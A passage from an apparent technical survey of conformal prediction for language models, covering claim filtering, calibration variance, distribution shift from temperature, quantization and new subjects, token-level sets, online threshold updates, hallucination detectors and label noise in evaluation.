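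But a user has only one calibration set, and coverage varies more between splits when the threshold depends on a trained network. For Mistral, the standard deviation of a category's coverage rose from about 3.7 points to 5.7. As a result, in a typical single split, scaled scores bring Mistral's coverage no closer to the target than a single threshold does. Gemma still benefits because it started with larger differences between categories. With about 90 test prompts per category, chance variation in the test data accounts for around four points of each single-split figure.

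The prompts also suited the method because their embeddings form well-separated clusters by category, so the network can easily identify a prompt about a landmark. The experiments do not measure coverage within a category. Cherian and colleagues found that popularity affects the error rate, but an encoder may well place prompts about a famous politician and an obscure one close together.

### Prompt-dependent thresholds for sampled answers

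*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the regression of Gibbs and colleagues to sets of sampled answers. Its method, Conditional Factuality Control (CFC), guarantees that the returned set contains at least one correct answer. Despite its name, CFC does not delete false claims, and the other answers in the set may be false.

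CFC samples several answers and scores each with a separate verifier model, where lower scores mean better answers. For each calibration question, CFC finds the lowest score of any correct answer. The regression predicts a high quantile of these scores from features of the question. For a new question, CFC keeps every sampled answer that scores at or below the predicted threshold. Hard questions therefore get looser thresholds and larger answer sets, whereas a filter for claims needs stricter thresholds on subjects where the model makes confident errors.

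The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA with a target of 80%. Ye and colleagues split the questions into two groups. The "hard" group contains those with the most varied answers or the worst verifier scores, about 7.5% of the total, and the other group contains the rest.

| Method | Coverage | Coverage in the worse group | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single threshold | 80.0% | 65.1% | 1.43 |
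| Quantile regression without conformal correction | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
| CFC, all accepted answers | 79.6% | 76.3% | 1.69 |
| CFC, shortened sets | 76.2% | 65.4% | 1.21 |

The version that Ye and colleagues call simply CFC shortens the sets by dropping every accepted answer sampled after the one with the best score. One of the dropped answers may be the only correct one. The coverage theorem applies only to the full set. At this target, shortening leaves overall coverage below 80% and removes almost all of the improvement in the worse group.

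Plain quantile regression gives the same results, so the conformal correction has no visible effect here. A more cautious variant of CFC also reaches exactly 76.3% in the worse group. This suggests that matchability is the limit and that about a quarter of the hard questions had no correct answer among the samples.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the target coverage was 95%. Ye and colleagues used the average verifier score and its square as features, but measured coverage in five bands of difficulty. Functions that pick out a single band are not in the class, so the theorem does not guarantee coverage within each band. In the worst band, coverage was 79.9% with a single threshold and 88.5% with shortened CFC sets, which contained 2.35 answers on average. A baseline that returned one answer per question had coverage of 86.5% in the worst band and 96.4% overall. Compared with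 this baseline, the shortened CFC sets had coverage two percentage points higher in the worst band but lower overall, at 94.8%.

The more cautious variant, CFC-PAC, lowers $\alpha$ slightly and is meant to guarantee coverage with probability at least $1-\delta$ over calibration sets. The guarantee requires a smoothness assumption about the scores. The tests on synthetic data used $\delta = 0.9$, so coverage was guaranteed only with probability at least 10%, although measured coverage was close to the target.

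### The cost in true claims

Scaling the scores moves deletions from one subject to another but hardly reduces the total. In Rubashevskii and colleagues' tests at the 80% target, the method removed 79% to 92% of the claims in each category. It removed 82.0% of the true claims in Mistral's answers and 80.7% of those in Gemma's. It kept an average of 3.73 claims per prompt for Mistral and 4.82 for Gemma, compared with 3.66 and 4.64 for a single threshold.

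Most of the deleted claims were true. About 19% of Mistral's claims were false, judging by how well random scores detected false claims. Out of 100 claims, roughly 81 were therefore true, and the filter deleted about 66 to remove 18 of the 19 false ones. If false claims were spread evenly over answers, keeping one claim at random would also give an error-free answer 81% of the time. Using the uncertainty score allows three to four claims to be kept instead of one.

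The method deletes claims partly because it requires every retained claim to be true. If errors were independent, each claim in a 20-claim answer would need a 98.9% probability of being true for the whole answer to be error-free 80% of the time. With five claims, 95.6% would be enough. Long answers therefore lose a larger share of their claims, even if each claim is as reliable as in a short answer.

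The rest comes from the score, which often ranks false claims as more trustworthy than true ones. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared six scores based on token probabilities and used the best, Claim Conditioned Probability. Its area under the precision-recall curve for finding false claims was 0.36 for Mistral, where random scores got 0.19 and a perfect score would get 1. Adapting the threshold to the prompt cannot correct this, because it leaves the order of claims within an answer unchanged. The system could delete the false claim about Parliament and keep the one about the High Court only if the score ranked the claim about Parliament as more doubtful.

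## How far the guarantee carries beyond the calibration set

Nearly every guarantee so far requires new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions. A team usually has a single calibration set and may keep using its threshold as subjects, settings and models change. Chance alone can move the threshold's coverage by a few percentage points, but a change in how the scores arise can lower it by much more.

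### The luck of one calibration set

The first section mentioned that long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution when questions are independent and scores have no ties. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) gives a short proof. Let $F$ be the distribution function of the scores, so that a threshold $\hat q$ covers a share $F(\hat q)$ of all new questions. Applying $F$ to the $n$ calibration scores turns them into independent uniform numbers between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score at rank $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, so its coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ uniform numbers, which has the distribution

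$$F(\hat q) \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

The mean is $k/(n+1)$, and the variance is approximately $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For a target of 90%, this gives:

| Calibration questions | Rank of the threshold | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 88% | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91st | 3.0 points | 23% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 901st | 0.95 points | 2% | almost none |

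A team that calibrates once draws one coverage value from this distribution and keeps it. If 100 calibration questions happen to produce a threshold with 85% coverage, the system will miss 15% of the time until someone recalibrates, however many questions it handles. The marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail determines how often a team gets a calibration set that produces low coverage.

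To have at least 90% coverage in at least 95% of calibration sets, the team should use the 96th smallest of 100 scores instead of the 91st, or the 916th of 1,000 instead of the 901st. The stricter rank adds far fewer extra answers with the larger set. The calculation requires independent questions, and ten questions about each of 100 articles may provide much less information than 1,000 unrelated ones.

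Checking the coverage on a test set adds more noise. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) shows that measured coverage follows a beta-binomial distribution. With 100 calibration questions and 100 test questions, its standard deviation is 4.2 points, so a measured coverage of 86% does not indicate a fault. With 1,000 calibration questions and 100 test questions, the standard deviation is still 3.1 points.

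### The same questions under different settings

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same, because the scores also depend on how the model runs. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied the temperature and the quantization (storing a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on questions with a fixed list of answers, using one minus the probability of an answer as its nonconformity score.

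Each model ran with 4-bit weights at a temperature of 0.5. The threshold came either from the same settings or from one of eleven other combinations. The target was 90%, and the table shows averages over the eight models.

| Questions | Coverage, same settings | Coverage, other settings on average | Coverage, worst other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
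| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBpedia-14 (text classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth dataset, the average coverage stayed within a few points of the target.

A threshold calibrated at one temperature can exclude correct answers at a lower one. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of 1, and the second answer is correct. Its score, one minus its probability, is 0.7, so a threshold of 0.75 includes it. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The correct answer's score rises to 0.80, and the same threshold excludes it. Calibrating at a low temperature and running at a high one would tend to make the sets too large.

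Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause the loss on its own. But their main experiments don't isolate quantization, because the averages for "other settings" always include thresholds calibrated at other temperatures.

One fix is to calibrate separately under every setting that might occur and use the largest threshold. This restored the target coverage in nearly all combinations of model and dataset, but it made the prediction sets larger. The guarantee covers only the settings used in calibration. If the team knows which settings it will use, it can calibrate under those and avoid the larger sets.

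The audit did not include scores based on sampled answers, but they are probably just as vulnerable. A lower temperature makes samples agree more often, whether or not they are right. A semantic entropy cutoff chosen at a temperature of 1 would therefore let more wrong answers through at 0.3.

An update to a model behind an API creates the same problem, because the calibration scores come from the old model and the new scores from the updated one. Doula and Mühlhäuser kept each model fixed, so their figures do not show how large this loss would be. Recalibration takes fairly little work for short questions, because the reference answers remain valid and the team only has to rerun the model and grade its new answers. It takes more work for methods that delete claims, because someone has to check every claim in the new model's answers.

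### Reweighting the calibration questions

New subjects change the questions themselves. The prompt-dependent thresholds of Rubashevskii and colleagues do not solve this, because their proof still assumes exchangeable data. Another approach is to give more weight to the calibration questions that resemble the new ones. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, do this with a method called DS-CP:

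1. Collect a batch of prompts from the new subject, without answers, and encode these and the calibration prompts with a sentence encoder.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. For a calibration prompt, let $\hat p$ be the estimated probability that it belongs to the new subject.
3. Give the prompt the weight $w_i = \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\cdot\frac{n}{m}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts and $m$ the number of new ones. This estimates how much more common such a prompt is in the new subject.
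4. Let $\lambda$ be the largest weight. The threshold is the smallest $q$ for which

$$\frac{\sum_{i:\,s_i \le q} w_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j + \lambda} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If all the weights are 1, the method is ordinary split conformal prediction, and $\lambda$ plays the role of the $+1$. The paper's abstract describes weighting by closeness to the test prompt, but the algorithm compares whole batches and computes one threshold for the entire new subject.

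Suppose a calibration set has 80 trivia questions and 20 medical ones, and the new questions are medical. The ordinary threshold at 90% leaves nine calibration scores above it. If all nine belong to medical questions, coverage on medical questions is only 55%. If each trivia question instead has a weight of 0.5 and each medical question a weight of 3, the weights sum to 100, and adding $\lambda = 3$ brings the total to 103. At most 10.3 of that total can lie above the threshold, and $\lambda$ takes up 3, which leaves room for at most two medical questions.

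Weighting also uses up data. A common measure of what remains is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which is 50 in the example. If a few questions carry most of the weight, $\lambda$ alone can exceed a share $\alpha$ of the total, and the method returns every possible answer.

An older method, weighted conformal prediction, uses the new prompt's own weight where DS-CP uses $\lambda$. It guarantees the target if the weights are exactly right and a given prompt has the same distribution of correct answers in both domains. But a new prompt with a weight of 15 would make up 13% of the total in the example, and the threshold would be infinite. DS-CP avoids this by giving up the exact guarantee. What remains is

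$$\mathbb{P}(Y \in C(X)) \ge 1-\alpha-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\pi_i\, d_i],$$

where $\pi_i$ is question $i$'s share of the total weight. The term $d_i$ is a total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. Here it measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when calibration question $i$ and the new question trade places. If scores are independent given the prompts, $d_i$ is at most twice the distance between the two questions' own score distributions. An average distance of 0.05 could therefore lower the guarantee from 90% to 80%.

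Estimating this distance requires answers from the new subject, and a team with enough of them can calibrate on them directly. The theorem describes when reweighting should help, but a user cannot compute a guaranteed error rate from it.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for 272 ordered pairs. With the ordinary threshold, every model had pairs with coverage well below 90%, and several had median coverage below 90%. The median alone is weak evidence of a shift, because roughly half of the pairs would fall below 90% by chance even without one. The pairs well below 90% are more convincing, because with about 590 questions per subject, chance variation in measured coverage has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

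DS-CP raised the median for every model and left fewer pairs far below the target, but its sets were modestly larger. It helped most where ordinary coverage was lowest, which Lin and colleagues present as evidence that it does more than enlarge all the sets. A uniformly higher threshold could produce a similar pattern, though, because coverage of 65% has more room to rise than coverage of 95%. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter $\alpha$, matched for set size, would show which explanation is right.

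Reweighting by prompt cannot correct for a change of temperature or model. The prompts would be the same before and after the change, so the classifier would find no difference and all the weights would stay close to 1.

### Tokens within one text

Tokens within a text are not exchangeable, since each depends on those before it. Token-level conformal methods build a set of possible next tokens. They start from nucleus sampling, a common way to generate text that picks each token at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, often 0.9.

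Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger (2023), in *Conformal Nucleus Sampling*, tested whether the smallest set of most likely tokens with total probability of at least $p = 0.9$ contains the actual next token 90% of the time. They ran OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences and recorded 245,923 next-token distributions. A token's nonconformity score was the total probability of all tokens at least as likely as the correct one. The models were overconfident, so covering 90% of tokens took a $p$ above 0.9. They were most overconfident when they seemed most certain, and overconfidence grew moderately with model size.

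Their method therefore sorts the distributions by entropy into ten equal groups and calibrates $p$ separately in each. To justify this, they cite a theorem for sequences in which distant parts are nearly independent. The theorem guarantees coverage of $1-\alpha-\eta$, where $\eta$ depends on how quickly the dependence fades and is hard to know for language. They also repeated the calibration with one token per sentence, which removes most of the dependence, and got similar thresholds.

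That check supports the guarantee for one randomly chosen token, but a sentence has many tokens. If each of 20 tokens had a 90% chance of being in its prediction set, independently of the others, all 20 would be in their sets about 12% of the time. The guarantee also concerns the token a human writer used next, so it does not limit how often the model generates false statements.

Ulmer, Zerva and Martins (2024), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Language Generation with Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the entropy groups with similar contexts. They store the model's internal vector $z_k$ and the nonconformity score for each token in the calibration texts. When the model generates a token, the method finds the 100 stored vectors closest to the current vector $z$ and gives each the weight

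$$w_k = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z-z_k\|^2}{\tau}\right).$$

It then computes a weighted threshold as in DS-CP, but with a fixed weight of 1 in place of $\lambda$. If the 100 neighbours have an average weight below 0.09, that 1 makes up more than a tenth of the total and the set becomes the whole vocabulary. Unfamiliar contexts therefore get larger sets. The parameter $\tau$ determines how far away a context has to be for this to happen.

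The table shows coverage at a 90% target and, in brackets, the average set size as a share of the vocabulary. The translation models are versions of M2M100, and all the models are small and predate 2023.

| Task and model size | Nucleus sampling | Calibrated by entropy | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English, 0.4 billion | 92.1% (48%) | 99.5% (94%) | 83.3% (17%) |
| German to English, 1.2 billion | 83.4% (38%) | 99.9% (99%) | 88.7% (25%) |
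| Web text, OPT 0.35 billion | 89.1% (5%) | 99.1% (90%) | 94.3% (17%) |
| Web text, OPT 1.3 billion | 89.5% (5%) | 99.1% (88%) | 95.4% (20%) |

Calibration by entropy reaches the coverage target by including almost every token in its sets. The nearest-neighbour sets are much smaller, but they miss the target on German translation, and Ulmer and colleagues could not raise the coverage by changing $\tau$ without making the sets trivially large. On web text, plain nucleus sampling comes within a percentage point of the target with far smaller sets, though its coverage varies more with set size. When sets were grouped by size, its lowest coverage in any group with the smaller OPT model was 71%, compared with 80% for nearest neighbours.

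Ulmer and colleagues simulated a shift by adding random noise to the models' vectors. The nearest-neighbour sets grew and coverage stayed close to the target, while plain nucleus sampling lost coverage on web text. Noise is a convenient test because the correct tokens remain known, but it may not resemble a change of subject. The method's proof also requires weights fixed in advance, but they acknowledge that the weights they use depend on the data.

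### Updating alpha from feedback

Online methods require no model of the shift. The version in the first section directly adjusts the threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the error level used to compute it:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is again 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With their step size, $\gamma = 0.005$, and a target of $\alpha = 0.1$, four questions might go as follows:

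| Question | Level used | Result | Next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | Covered | 0.1005 |
| 2 | 0.1005 | Missed | 0.0960 |
| 3 | 0.0960 | Missed | 0.0915 |
| 4 | 0.0915 | Covered | 0.0920 |

With 1,000 calibration scores, a level of 0.0920 moves the threshold from the 901st smallest score to the 909th. The level adjusts slowly. If a shift raises the miss rate to 30%, the level falls by only 0.001 per question on average, and at that rate it takes about 50 questions to fall from 0.10 to 0.05. A larger step makes the level adjust faster but also makes the set sizes fluctuate more.

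For any sequence of questions, however they change,

$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

Summing the updates shows that the average error minus $\alpha$ equals $(\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1})/(T\gamma)$. The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. If it falls below 0, the method returns every possible answer, which cannot miss, so the level rises, and if it exceeds 1, the method returns an empty set, which must miss, so the level falls.

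The bound is loose for short sequences. With $\gamma = 0.005$ it equals $181/T$, so it allows an average miss rate of up to 28% after 1,000 questions and guarantees a rate within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100. With $\gamma = 0.05$, 1,900 questions are enough. The sets can be useless even when the average is exactly on target, since a method that returned every answer for nine questions out of ten and no answers for the tenth would miss exactly 10%.

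The proof also fails for sets of sampled answers, because no such set can cover an unmatchable question, one where no sampled answer matches the correct answer. If 40% of questions are unmatchable, the miss rate stays at 40% or more even as the level keeps falling.

The main practical obstacle is that every update needs feedback. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a setting where the true value becomes known after every prediction, as it does for a daily stock price. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually doesn't know the answer. If users report only half of the misses and the system counts the rest as successes, an update that brings the reported miss rate to 10% leaves the true miss rate at 20%.

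*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) tested online methods on real model outputs. In one experiment, GPT-2 (released in 2019) continued 4,000 prompts, and a classifier rated the toxicity of each continuation. A rating above the current threshold counted as a violation, and the target violation rate was 10%. The prompts came in four bands of toxicity, in varying order. With a threshold fixed at the start, the violation rate was 14.4% over the 150 prompts after each change of band. Updating the threshold online reduced the rate to between 9% and 10%.

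Their own method combined the update with weights for similar and recent prompts. On artificial data, after a shift, removing the update raised violations from 9.0% to 21.4%. The weights made at most about half a percentage point of difference compared with unweighted updating at equal strictness. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced DtACI, a successor to the original update that runs several step sizes at once and favours those that have worked best. DtACI matched or beat the weighted method in most settings. DS-CP uses different weights and works without feedback, so this result is not direct evidence against it.

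A second experiment tested a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and the model answered 60.5% correctly. The score was one minus the probability of the correct answer. Its median varied from 0.10 to 0.55 across four broad subject areas, but its 90% quantile varied only from 0.955 to 0.980. The threshold depends on the upper end of the scores, so even a fixed threshold kept its coverage when the subject changed. Opoku and Banahene had decided beforehand that the system would abstain or ask for review whenever the threshold was above 0.5. Every method met the target error rate and intervened on at least 99.9% of the questions.

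## When coverage holds but the score cannot tell right from wrong

A system that intervenes on 99.9% of questions, like the one in the MMLU experiment, meets its error target but saves almost no work. Conformal calibration cannot prevent this, because its guarantees hold even for random scores. The table shows how a random score makes the results less useful under four kinds of guarantee.

| Guarantee | With a perfect score | With a random score |
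|---|---|---|
| A detector flags at least 95% of wrong answers | Flags no right answers | Flags 95% of right answers |
| An abstention rule accepts at least 90% of right answers | Accepts no wrong answers | Accepts 90% of wrong answers |
| At most 10% of questions get a wrong answer, from a model that is right half the time | Answers 60% of questions | Answers 20% of questions |
| A set chosen from ten candidates contains the correct one 90% of the time | Contains one answer | Contains nine answers on average |

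AUROC gives a rough idea of the cost. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. A detector that flags 95% of wrong answers then also flags a share

$$\Phi\big(1.645-\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\big)$$

of the right ones, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 0.8 gives 68% false alarms and 0.9 gives 43%. Getting down to 10% takes an AUROC of about 0.98. Real scores can do better than the formula. ACSE, with an AUROC of 0.88, accepted 31% of wrong answers at a cutoff that accepted 95% of right ones, where the formula predicts 49%. Still, a 95% target is very demanding for scores with AUROCs around 0.8.

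### Comparing answers with documents

Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, gives an extreme example of valid coverage with a useless score. The study concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and a language model answers from them. An answer is faithful if the documents support it and hallucinated if they do not. Sinha's detector averages three scores, all higher for more suspicious answers:

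- **Embedding score.** This is $1-\max_d \cos(\phi(r),\phi(d))$, where $r$ is the answer, $d$ ranges over the documents and $\phi$ is a version of BGE, the contrastive encoder in EGKE.
- **Entailment score.** An NLI model estimates how strongly the best-matching document entails each sentence of the answer. The score is one minus the lowest of these estimates, so a single unsupported sentence raises it.
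- **Token score.** This is the share of content words in the answer that have no sufficiently similar word in the documents.

ACSE calibrates on right answers, but Sinha calibrates on hallucinated ones. The threshold is the $\lceil (n+1)\alpha\rceil$-th smallest of their $n$ scores, and the detector flags every new answer at or above it. The intended guarantee is

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{flagged} \mid \text{hallucinated}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

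The printed formula rounds the rank up, but it should round down. With 629 calibration answers and $\alpha = 0.05$, the printed formula gives coverage of 94.92%, so the error is harmless here. More importantly, the guarantee does not limit how many faithful answers the detector flags. The table shows results at a 95% target.

| Dataset | Source of the hallucinated answers | Hallucinated answers flagged | Faithful answers flagged |
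|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped between questions | 95.8% | 0% |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 94.5% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 | 94.5% | 87.7% |
| WikiBio | GPT-3 | 96.5% | 50% |

Swapped answers are easy to detect because they have little to do with the document. Their average score was 0.49, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers, and the two groups did not overlap. A threshold of 0.3 would have caught nearly every swapped answer without a false alarm. The conformal threshold was higher, at 0.474, because it is set using only hallucinated answers and by design misses about 5% of them. At $\alpha = 0.2$, the method missed 19% without reducing false alarms.

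On HaluEval, the detector did worse at the 95% target than random scores, which would have flagged about 95% of faithful answers. Loosening the target did not help, since the detector still flagged 90% of the faithful answers when it caught 81% of the hallucinated ones. If 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated and the rates at the 95% target hold exactly, the detector flags all 900 faithful answers and about 95 hallucinated ones. The only answers it lets through are about five hallucinated ones.

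Sinha also showed GPT-4o-mini each document and answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. This judge flagged 67% of the hallucinated answers and 7% of the faithful ones (95% confidence interval 3.4% to 13.7%). (The abstract calls the judge GPT-4, and an appendix gives 11% instead of 7%.) In the example with 1,000 answers, the judge would let 870 through, of which 33 are hallucinated. At the same 67% detection rate, the embedding detector flags about 78% of faithful answers, so the judge's lower false-alarm rate is not just a result of catching fewer hallucinations.

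The judge has no guarantee, however, and conformal calibration could not give it a useful one, because it replies with one word and its score therefore has only two values. It labels a third of the hallucinated answers faithful, so a threshold that caught 95% of them would have to flag every answer. Calibration would need a finer score, such as the probability that the judge assigns to the word "hallucination".

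### How much weight the result can bear

*The Semantic Illusion* is a single-author preprint about models from 2024 or earlier, and some of its figures rest on very few answers. The RAGTruth test had only 65 faithful answers, so the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is wide, running from 77.2% up to 94.5%, the rate that random numbers would give. Sinha reports similar rates for each family of models and concludes that the failure does not depend on the model, but 65 answers split between three families are too few to establish that. In WikiBio, 92% of the 238 biographies are hallucinated, which leaves about 19 faithful ones. Even if the test included all of them, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

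HaluEval has larger samples, but many of its false answers come from ChatGPT, which was instructed to write plausible ones. These may be harder to detect than errors a model makes unprompted. Sinha manually checked 30 examples and found that 87% were subtle rewordings or inferences.

Sinha argues that embedding-based detection gets worse as models improve, because training on human feedback makes their errors more plausible. To support this, Sinha compares GPT-3's biographies with ChatGPT's answers, which differ in task and dataset as well as in model. Sinha also describes the scores on WikiBio as reversed relative to HaluEval, but in the published averages, hallucinated answers score higher on both datasets (0.162 versus 0.066 on WikiBio and 0.332 versus 0.302 on HaluEval).

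It is also too strong to conclude that all methods based on semantic similarity fail. An ensemble of two NLI models caught 93% of HaluEval's hallucinated answers and flagged 57% of the faithful ones. That is too many false alarms for most uses, but far fewer than the 93% that random scores would be expected to flag. The evidence of failure is strongest for sentence embeddings, since a larger encoder from OpenAI also flagged every faithful answer.

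Later work supports the view that a model reading the text can find these errors. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests Jev, a model trained by reinforcement learning to make calibrated decisions. On RAGTruth, Jev had an AUROC of 0.79 when asked a general question and 0.88 when asked about faithfulness. By the formula above, a detector with an AUROC of 0.88 would still wrongly flag about half the faithful answers if it had to catch 95% of the unfaithful ones. So some of the false alarms in Sinha's results come from the target itself.

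None of this tests CSS directly, because CSS compares sampled answers with each other. A document's vector is a poor check on any single fact because the document usually contains many others. Two short answers to the same question are easier to compare. But both comparisons are less reliable when an encoder gives similar vectors to texts that differ in one fact, and Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.91 for such pairs of answers.

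### Answers that are consistently wrong

Scores that compare sampled answers cannot detect an error that the model repeats every time. Even a perfect encoder would not help, because the answers all mean the same thing. The degree score, the eigenvalue score, semantic entropy and the kernel entropies all take their lowest value in this case.

Karimi and colleagues call this the "wrong-consensus trap" and designed ACSE partly to avoid it. Yet ACSE leaves a score of zero unchanged, so it accepts every unanimous wrong answer whatever the cutoff. Sampling can easily hide a model's doubt. In their example, the model gives Sydney a probability of 70% and Canberra 30%. If the choice comes down to one token, ten samples at a temperature of 1 all name Sydney only 3% of the time. At ACSE's temperature of 0.3, Sydney's probability rises to 94%, and all ten samples name it 56% of the time.

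ACSE also uses nucleus sampling with a limit of 0.9. Standard software applies the temperature first, and Sydney's 94% then exceeds the limit on its own. The model would never produce Canberra, so the nine-to-one split in the example could not occur.

A higher temperature or the model's token probabilities would reveal this kind of doubt. They would not help if the model gave Sydney a probability of 99%. That takes information from outside the model's own answers:

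- A judge can compare the answer with a retrieved document, as in Sinha's test, if the document contains the relevant fact.
- A second language model can answer the same question. This fails if both models learned the same misconception.
- A classifier can learn from labelled examples which internal vectors accompany wrong answers. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) notes that such classifiers often generalise poorly to new domains.

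Rewording the question may also break a false consensus, but only if the error depends on the wording.

Consistent errors limit how low the error rate of any agreement-based rule can go. If 15% of a model's unanimous answers are wrong, a rule that accepts only unanimous answers has a 15% error rate among the answers it accepts, and no stricter cutoff exists. The system must then either accept that error rate or abstain on every question.

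Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' match count could not meet a 10% target on TriviaQA, so Gemini Pro must have given unanimous answers that the automatic grading marked wrong on about a tenth of the questions or more.

Azizi's 2026 results imply a similar rate for Qwen3-8B on search queries. The answer sets contained 1.20 groups on average, and 30% lacked a correct answer. Every set has at least one group, so at most 20% had two or more. At least 10% of questions therefore got a set with only one group, which was wrong. The encoder may have merged different answers in some of these groups.

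In ACSE's results on TriviaQA, at most about a quarter of Mistral 7B's wrong answers came with samples that formed a single group. Such answers have a score of zero, so ACSE accepts all of them. At a cutoff that accepted 90% of right answers, it accepted 28% of wrong answers in total. (Another table in the paper gives 24% for the same model and dataset.) These figures don't apply to current frontier models, whose rates could be quite different.

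### What counts as correct

Every guarantee so far concerns answers that a labelling procedure marks as correct. If the procedure makes mistakes, the guarantee still holds for the labels but may fail for the truth. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of questions on which the labels wrongly count the system's output as correct. A guarantee of $1-\alpha$ for the labels then gives only

$$\mathbb{P}(\text{output is truly correct}) \ge 1-\alpha-\varepsilon.$$

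With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the true rate may be as low as 85%. More calibration questions do not reduce $\varepsilon$.

The main tables for CSS count an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L overlap with the reference is above 0.3. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Dividing its length by the number of words in the answer gives the precision $P$, and dividing by the number in the reference gives the recall $R$. The score is $2PR/(P+R)$. It can fail in both directions:

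| Reference | Answer | ROUGE-L | Label | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | It is Canberra | 0.50 | Right | Right |
| Canberra | The capital of Australia is Canberra | 0.29 | Wrong | Right |
| Lake Victoria | Lake Superior | 0.50 | Right | Wrong |

With a one-word reference, a correct answer of five words passes and one of six words fails.

Ao and colleagues also used GPT-3.5 as a grader, with a threshold of 0.7 on its correctness score. GPT-3.5 answered 39.8% of Natural Questions correctly by word overlap but over 95% by its own grading, so at least one of these labels must be badly wrong. The labels were closer for the other models. LLaMA got 19.3% by word overlap and 23.6% by GPT-3.5's grading, and OPT got 9.1% and 8.6%. The large gap for GPT-3.5 could mean that it wrote longer answers, which ROUGE-L penalises, or that it graded its own answers too leniently. CSS's advantage over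 NLI on LLaMA and OPT appeared with both labels, so it does not depend on word overlap alone.

Karimi and colleagues label an answer correct if its cosine similarity with the reference passes a threshold. If the reference is Canberra and the encoder places Sydney close enough to it, Sydney is labeled correct. The ACSE guarantee covers the answers labeled correct by this rule, whether or not they are true.

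Model judges are usually better, but they also make mistakes. *Just Ask Jev* describes a judge that missed an error in a RAGTruth answer, a death toll of 224 that was not in the source. Rubashevskii and colleagues, whose filter deletes doubtful claims, used GPT-4o to mark claims as true or false and compared its labels with human judgement on 40 claims. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.898. Most disagreements were true claims that GPT-4o marked false.

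Marking a true claim as false does not break the guarantee, but it can lower the answer's calibration score, which makes the threshold stricter and deletes more text. If GPT-4o makes this mistake on 2% of true claims, an answer with 17 true claims has a 29% chance of containing at least one mislabelled claim. Marking a false claim as true can loosen the threshold and break the guarantee. A sample of 40 is too small to rule this out, because even if it contained no such mistake, the actual rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

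### Labels that flatter a score

Label errors also distort AUROC, and their effect depends on whether they are related to the score. Suppose first that the two are independent once we know whether an answer is really right. Let $p$ be the share of truly right answers among those labelled right, and $q$ the share among those labelled wrong. If the true AUROC is $A$, the measured value is on average

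$$\tfrac12+(p-q)\big(A-\tfrac12\big).$$

With $p = 0.95$, $q = 0.10$ and $A = 0.85$, this is 0.80. Every score moves towards 0.5 by the same factor, so comparisons between scores stay fair.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that the comparison becomes biased if the label errors correlate with the score. Its main example is length. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, half are long, and length is unrelated to correctness. A score that equals the length then has an AUROC of 0.5. If the labels mark every long answer as wrong, all the answers labelled right are short, two thirds of those labelled wrong are long, and the useless score gets an AUROC of 0.83.

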